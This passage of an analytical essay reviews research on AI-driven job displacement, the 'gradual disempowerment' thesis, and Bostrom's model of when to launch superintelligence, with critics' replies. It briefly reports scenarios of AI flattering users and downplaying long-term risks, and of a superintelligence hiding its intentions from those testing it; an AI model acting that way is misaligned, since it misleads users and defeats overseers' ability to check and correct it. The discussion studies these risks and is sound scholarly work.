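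*We Were The Robots*, a working paper by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), reports some of the steps in between. People more exposed to automation thought their economic situation was worse, were less satisfied with democracy, and had less confidence that they could influence politics. That last finding matters for whether people can organise. Farm labourers in 1830 who lived in the same village and had the same grievance could act together within days. Someone who loses factory work through a hiring freeze, while his old workmates scatter to other jobs, may have nobody to organise with and may express his anger only by voting.

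The exposure measure includes the pace of adoption, but a person can also score high because their likely jobs were easy to automate, so the result doesn't separate the speed of automation from its amount. It does suggest that politics can change without an abrupt collapse, since robots entered European factories over decades. Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, sees a reason for optimism in that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to do well and so produce money that a government could redistribute.

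AI has not had the same effect so far. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Many of them do well-paid office work and may expect AI to help them. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not yet divided voters. Respondents knew little about AI, but pessimism about its effect on jobs was widespread, and they wanted the government to act.

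Those office workers could change their minds if they came to see AI as a replacement. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* analyses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy. Experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States suggest that this belief causes some of the dissatisfaction. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that, among 6,056 Americans and Canadians, people who saw AI as a threat were more likely to support policies that delay job losses.

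If beliefs matter this much, a political crisis could come before machines overtake people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, causing it to fail. His term "social singularity" means a break in society that people cause because they expect machines to overtake them. He also thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise than those of the past, because many are skilled professionals. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

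One experiment gives that idea little support. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would take jobs, giving the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing work, perhaps because the nearer dates seemed harder to believe. Predicting a fast change therefore may not alarm people much, though living through one could be very different. None of these studies compares a fast displacement with a slow one of the same size.

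### How a slow change could take power from people

Hillis thought people would get used to gradual change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could get used to one change after another until they no longer had any influence over their own societies. The argument does not require any AI to rebel or seek power.

They first explain why governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control as voters and consumers. The rest of their influence comes from institutions' dependence on them, since a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers. People can easily underestimate how much this dependence protects them because no society has ever managed without its people.

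In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If machines did the work, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government that collected its taxes from machine-run firms would lose little revenue by neglecting schools. It would also have less to fear from its citizens, because soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated forces might obey the order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments can do without taxing their citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

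Their argument about culture is similar. In the past, an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them or lose ground to healthier communities. If AI systems wrote and circulated most of what people read, a destructive ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed its human followers.

Each step in a gradual replacement would look sensible to whoever took it. A firm that had people check every decision would lose business to a firm that didn't. Students would avoid training for work that machines might soon do, which would leave fewer people able to do it and give employers another reason to automate. Governments that refused to use AI in administration or defence would fall behind rival states. Even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, together they could move the economy away from what people need.

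People might grow richer even as their share of total income shrinks. Suppose total output grew by 10% a year and the income that people controlled grew by 2%. After 40 years their income would have more than doubled, but their share of the total would have fallen to about a twentieth of its starting level. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from an absolute form in which people can no longer meet basic needs. The absolute form could come about if machines outbid people for land and energy, as Moravec feared, or if firms stopped maintaining the supply chains that only humans use.

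The passage from Kaczynski that Joy quotes describes a similar drift into dependence. If people instead kept control of the machines, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to hold that control and everyone else to be superfluous, reduced to "the status of domestic animals" even under kind rulers. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think something like this second outcome is more likely than a drift into dependence.

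### Property, votes and the chance to correct course

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition from endless copies might push those wages very low, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners could also have AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the markets. The result would be extreme inequality among people rather than a loss of power by everyone. The notes estimate that all humans losing power to AI that does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with harmful goals.

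This objection offers little comfort to most people. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares loses influence whether it passes to machines or to a few hundred owners. But the objection does change the remedy, because if the owners hold the power, other people can try to tax them or take it back.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, doubts that ownership would last. In an interview with Wiblin, he compared future owners to modern monarchs, who in theory own everything but in practice decide very little. A small group who produced nothing and made no decisions might formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, and he is not sure that anyone would keep respecting their claim. He adds that the claim might survive, since keeping humans alive would take very little of such an economy's resources. The comparison is also less worrying than he suggests,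 because European monarchs lost their power largely through civil wars and revolutions, so they knew they were losing it, and some of their descendants are still rich.

People can keep their votes and legal rights after the economy stops needing their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so resource income doesn't always make a government ignore its citizens. But pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves, and most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay tax. Kulveit and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which a state needs almost none of its citizens, and it is unknown how such a state would treat them.

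Perhaps the most important disagreement is over whether people would notice and correct the problem. The notes argue that much of the work on it can wait, because a slow process gives people years to study the problem with help from very capable AI. They add that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would not let themselves lose control if honest AI advisers warned them in time.

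Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would limit the damage. Earlier disruptions brought organised resistance, from the Luddites of 1811 to the Swing rioters, and he thinks people who lost their jobs and their influence would resist again. He also expects countries to differ, which makes people less likely to lose power everywhere at once. The European Union's stronger protection for workers, for example, might absorb shocks that would divide the United States.

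Kulveit and colleagues answer some of this in advance. Police with good enough AI could predict a protest and prevent it. Competition between states would put pressure on any country that held back. A remedy in one part of society can also weaken another. If the government replaces lost wages with regular payments, people keep their incomes, but they now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. This turns an economic problem into a political one, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

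The notes describe how the warnings might fail. In this scenario, companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, because customers prefer it. Most people stop caring what happens in twenty years, and many decide that machines may as well pursue their own goals. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth and their influence shrink. The notes describe this as plausible, but only if the AI is at least mildly unfaithful to its users' interests. They also argue that such partial unfaithfulness probably wouldn't last, since people would have millions of AI systems working to fix it.

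However, the slow scenario may not be as quiet as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A fall in labour's share from 60% towards zero would appear in official statistics long before it was complete. Their illustration follows Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages collapse before machines have taken over every task. People would certainly notice that collapse, and they would still be doing some of the work, so a strike could still disrupt production. The change would stay quiet only if incomes held up while wages disappeared, which is most likely where people already live on investments or government payments.

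It may also be wrong for people to keep every decision, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that really served people's interests might govern better. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate has not lost control of her life in any way that matters. But she can choose another surgeon next time, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about arrangements that nobody can later undo.

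### Comparing the two failures

| | Fast displacement | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | People in mid-career who live on wages, and the places where they live | At first people who own little, later perhaps everyone, including people not yet born |
| When people would notice | Within months, as layoffs rise | Perhaps not for decades, if incomes keep rising |
| Whether the harm can be reversed | Partly, since money can replace income but not lost years of a career | Fairly easily while people still do much of the work, and perhaps not at all later |

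The evidence for the fast failure is much stronger than the evidence for the slow one. The threshing machine riots happened, and economists have measured what displaced workers lose for the rest of their careers. The case for the slow failure rests on argument, because the situation has no precedent and the closest examples, such as rentier states, match it only in part. But its possible harm is much larger, because it could affect every later generation. Someone could reasonably think it unlikely and still want governments to guard against it.

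Slow replacement gives people more time to act but less reason to act in any given year. A government facing mass unemployment has to respond before the next election. If labour's share of income instead falls by half a percentage point a year, successive governments can put off responding for decades, and by the time the fall looks serious, workers may have lost most of their bargaining power. Slow change is therefore not automatically safer, even though it is much easier on people in the middle of their careers.

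One failure could also lead to the other. If machines displaced workers within a few years, a government would probably respond with emergency payments. Those payments might prevent riots but leave most people dependent on the state for life. A parliament can cut such payments by an ordinary vote, whereas personally owned shares or a constitutional right would be harder to take away. Courts and governments would still have to enforce either one, so neither fully answers the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues. Workers would also find it easier to win such guarantees while employers still needed their labor. American screenwriters had bargaining power in 2023 because the studios could not make films without them.

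## What an earlier or later arrival is worth to people alive now

Machines that could do nearly all human work might also cure diseases and slow ageing, or they might kill everyone. The earlier they arrive, the more of today's population will still be alive to benefit or suffer.

### Who would live to see it

About a quarter of the world's 8.3 billion people are under 15, and about a tenth are 65 or over. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years. The figures in the table are rough estimates based on rounded age groups and death rates consistent with that life expectancy, assuming those rates stay the same.

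| Age in 2026 | Share of population | Alive in 2050 | Alive in 2100 | Alive in 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 25% | 97% | 42% | 0% |
| 15–29 | 23% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| 30–44 | 21% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 45–64 | 21% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 77% | 12% | 0% |

About 6.4 billion of the people alive now would still be alive in 2050, and a billion in 2100. By 2150 everyone now alive would be at least 123, and nobody is known to have lived past 122. If ordinary medical progress added about six years to people's lives, the share still alive in 2100 would rise to nearly a fifth.

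If AI Impacts' respondents are right about the dates, about 86% of people alive today would live until machines could do every task (2042), but only about one in eight would live until machines could do every occupation (2098). Many who saw machines match humans would die before the replacement was complete. If machines did 10% of the work in 2050 and took 32 years to reach 90%, as tractors did, about a third of today's people would still be alive in 2082.

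### A bet on a much longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive now should want developers to launch superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. He compares building such machines to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have, because without the machines 170,000 people will go on dying every day.

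His simplest model has two options, never launching or launching now with a probability *x* that everyone dies at once. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is life expectancy at birth minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching then raises life expectancy if

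(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

so the highest tolerable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest tolerable risk would be a third.

The general condition allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate *m*, people have 1/*m* years left on average, so the two futures are worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

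*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

| Quality of later life compared with now | Tolerable risk if people then live 1,400 years | Tolerable risk if they live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth understates the years people have left, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood. The true average is probably nearer 45 years, but using that figure hardly changes the 97%, which depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years.

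### How long to wait for safer machines

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe would be *p*₀ if developers launched today, and that it falls at a continuous rate *r* as researchers make the machines safer. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year who would otherwise have had a chance at a very long life. Rearranging the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the two effects balance when the remaining risk has fallen to

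*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Launching is better than waiting only below *p**. If safety never improves, *r* is zero and *p** is 97%, as before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk now is 20% | Wait if risk now is 50% | Wait if risk now is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
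| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily, because the safety work is soon done if it improves very fast, and there is little reason to wait if it hardly improves. When risk falls by 10% a year, people in this model should accept a nearly one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

Three further assumptions change the waiting time. The table below adds them one after another, with risk falling by 10% a year.

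| Assumptions | Wait if risk now is 20% | Wait if risk now is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

If future years are discounted at 3% a year, the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 expected without one are worth about 18. The tolerable risk with no safety progress therefore falls from 97% to 44%. A better life after the launch strengthens the case against delay, but at this discount rate and the assumed rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching while the risk was above 34%.

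Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. Bostrom models this by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, and takes the strength of the effect from health economics studies. Those studies concerned lives of ordinary length, so it is a guess that the same pattern holds over 1,400 years.

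### Pausing after the machines exist

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers finish a system, because they can then test the system itself and use its abilities to help them. In one scenario, the system is finished in five years, and risk falls by 5% a year until then. Afterwards it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% from then on. At those rates, the first 16 months of a pause starting when the system is finished would remove nearly half the remaining risk, which would take 12 or 13 years at the earlier pace.

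The best pause in this scenario is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 16 months if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. If the risk was 20% and developers could also choose how soon to finish the system, they would do best to finish it at once and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, which he assumes and does not measure.

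He also considers tests that the system may pass or fail. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so a few passes barely help distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though repeated failures do show that a system is very dangerous. The best launch date then depends on the results. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In his scenarios, this sometimes lengthens the average wait and sometimes shortens it.

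The danger of dying from other causes could also change. Waiting would be riskier if advanced but still limited AI made war or engineered disease more likely, and much less risky if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a therapy, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then postpone the launch for 50 years at less risk to themselves than a ten-year wait carries today.

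A real pause could go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Work might move to secret or military projects, or computing power might accumulate and make the eventual launch more abrupt. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months. He says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

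### Why the old should be in more of a hurry than the young

In the model, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. This makes the average remaining life 40 years, but it greatly exaggerates how many people will die soon. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. In the model, 45% of people alive today die by 2050, compared with 23% in the estimate at the start of this section.

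This simplification matters more than discounting or risk aversion. Using the actual death rate in the formula for *p**, and letting it rise as today's people age, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about nine years when the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 16 when it starts at 50%. Bostrom reasonably advised readers of the online version not to dwell on the exact numbers, but the correction mostly lengthens the best wait, which weakens his conclusion that the best delays tend to be short.

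Using actual death rates also makes the conflict between age groups much sharper. The table again assumes that risk falls by 10% a year and that a year of life is equally good before and after the launch.

| Person in a rich country | Chance of dying this year | Highest risk at which to launch now |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 20 | 0.07% | 0% |
| Aged about 60 | 1% | 8% |
| Aged about 85 | 10% | 48% |

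A 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. Waiting another year would therefore not raise her risk of death, though she would still lose something if life after the launch were much better. An 85-year-old, or a seriously ill person of any age, may not live to see a later launch. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

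The best launch date depends on how much each group's interests count. Bostrom argues that it moves earlier under a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries.

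If a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, the opposite conclusion follows and the young would have the stronger claim, since an early launch could deprive them of years that the old have already enjoyed. Bostrom rejects this idea, arguing that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

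Family ties reduce the conflict. A grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, and they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible for adults who are fond of each other, but less so for parents of small children, many of whom would give up much of their own lives to spare a child even a small risk.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live longer

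In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. One reader pointed out that the simple model would then favour killing 97% of people today to give the other 3% another 1,400 years, which almost anyone would find monstrous. The model favours this for the same reason it favours a 97% risk of killing everyone, which is that average remaining life expectancy would rise slightly, from 40 years to 42.

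The reader then argued that the original gamble is worse, because the 3% could have children and carry on what people value, while a failed launch would leave nobody alive. Choosing the survivors at random or keeping families together would make the deal less unfair but still unacceptable. The same comparison applies to the more elaborate models at any level of risk where their results favour launching.

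Bostrom replied that 97% was the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to proceed is not, even if the results are the same. A random selection would also give everyone an equal chance but very unequal outcomes, and some people object to that inequality in itself.

Those differences are real and explain part of the horror. But a developer who launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue, and most of the people at risk would have had no say. The reply also gives anyone who cares whether humanity survives no reason to reject the reader's comparison of outcomes.

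### Consent and the wish for a world that goes on

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström mainly demands consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If their preferences differ that much from those Bostrom's model assumes, acting on the model would be extreme paternalism.

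Häggström also objects to how the paper presents its view. Bostrom can tell critics that he has only calculated what follows from one moral assumption, while politicians and company directors remember the comparison to surgery and the advice to hurry. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for what he publishes first and what he leaves for later. In criticising a different essay, he warns that a dangerous superintelligence might hide its intentions from the people examining it. If it did, pausing after the capability is reached would remove much less risk than Bostrom assumes.

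Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related objection in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Even a person-affecting view ought to count these wishes, since existing people have them, but the paper's model counts only years of life and their quality.

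Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said the paper studies one component of a more complicated morality, and that he would not endorse its viewpoint as the whole truth. He argued that an analysis of risks and benefits can help whoever makes the decision, without settling who that should be. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis, which he admitted he might never write. That is a large omission, because this may be the wish most people would mention first.

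Another commenter calculated how much concern for future generations changes the result. In the case where risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, he supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and by the model's formula the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. These people would still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. If they gave up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case he tried. The model's case for launching early is therefore fragile, because giving up a modest share of a very large expected gain allows a long delay.

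How much people care about later generations is harder to establish. One critic pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones and leave their successors large debts. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. These facts suggest that concern for the distant future is weak in everyday decisions, but they don't suggest that it is zero, and the calculation above requires only a little concern.

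### Would a long life follow?

A successful launch might not give people 1,400 years. Ageing could be hard to reverse even for a superintelligence, trials of a treatment could take decades, or the owners of the machines might keep the treatment for themselves. Suppose a person who survives the launch has a 10% chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise gets her usual 40. The average is then 176 years, and the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the average is 54 years and the tolerable risk is about 25%. The arithmetic is the same if one person in a hundred is certain to get the treatment and the rest never do.

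Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled the machines, everyone else might live for centuries in servitude, and a longer life would then be worse than a shorter one. The paper's model leaves out this possibility because it assigns a positive value to life after a successful launch.

Others thought it wrong to treat superintelligence as the only escape from ageing. Better medicine might extend life without it, and some people hope that cryonics, freezing bodies for later revival, could let them survive a long delay. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but said that hardly anyone chooses cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. He said that he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily as an illustration, and that his fuller models do not always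 favour an immediate launch even if people would live for a billion years. That is true of the models with discounting, because at 3% a year the distant centuries count for almost nothing. His reply does not address whether the treatment would work or reach most people.

### Counting people who are not yet born

An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom applied this view to the timing of new technology in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). His later *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarizes the earlier paper as finding that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential.

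If civilisation could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds ten million years to its expected future. A delay of a century, or even a million years, would subtract far less. The 170,000 deaths a day also matter on this view, but they are few compared with the lives that extinction would prevent.

This does not mean that people should wait forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. The formula for *p** still works if *m*₀ becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and *m*₁ is close to zero. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then about 29 years away, when the AI risk is below 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the wait falls to about eight years. A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom summarises, also balances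 the danger of launching against the danger of waiting.

Someone who takes the impersonal view therefore needs to know how dangerous the world is without superintelligence, while someone who takes the person-affecting view mainly needs to know how soon people will die anyway. They can still agree if the starting risk is low, or if safety work succeeds fast enough that nobody has to wait long.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

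Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) models a related choice. As Bostrom describes it, a planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The best number of years depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Suppose, as a simplification, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. One more year of AI raises their consumption by a tenth for the rest of their lives, but carries a 1% chance of ending those lives. The gain outweighs the risk in this example, and would do so as long as people valued a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption.

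If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people reach that point after 40 years, having accepted a total risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they reach it after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. As people get richer, they value their lives more and gain less from extra consumption, so comfortable people have less reason to gamble for growth.

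In Jones's model, people accept a much higher risk to their lives if AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because extra years of life lose their value much more slowly than extra consumption does. The case for hurrying AI for the sake of people alive now therefore depends far more on medicine than on wealth. Machines that could do everyone's job but did not slow ageing would justify only a small risk, at least for people who already live well.

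### If nobody alive will see it

All these calculations change if machines reach parity centuries from now. The median of Hanson's tally was 2392, more than two hundred years after everyone now living will have died, so the machines could neither add 1,400 years to their lives nor take 40 away. On a strictly person-affecting view, whether the replacement was kind or brutal would matter to us only through our wishes for our descendants and for the things we hope will outlast us.

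The same view would give us a strong reason to bring the date forward if we could. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, capability is 20 years away and the risk is 20%. People alive now would do best to reach that capability immediately and launch 16 months later. They would get the benefits themselves, while the safety work they skipped would mostly have protected people who did not yet exist. One critic noted that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality.

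Discounting across centuries gives an equally odd result. At 3% a year, the deaths of 8.3 billion people in 2392 would count as much as about 140,000 deaths today, fewer than now occur in a single day. Bostrom uses the 3% rate for how people value their own later years. It is much harder to defend for comparing two people, since being born later does not make someone's death less bad for her.

If people who are not yet born count, we owe them at least some care not to close off their choices, for example by giving machines powers that no later generation could take back. But we can do only so much more for them. The year 2392 is as far ahead of us as 1660 is behind, and someone in 1660 who wanted to protect us from machines would not have known where to begin. Founding the Royal Society was probably the most useful thing Londoners did for us that year, and they founded it for their own reasons,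 not to help us.
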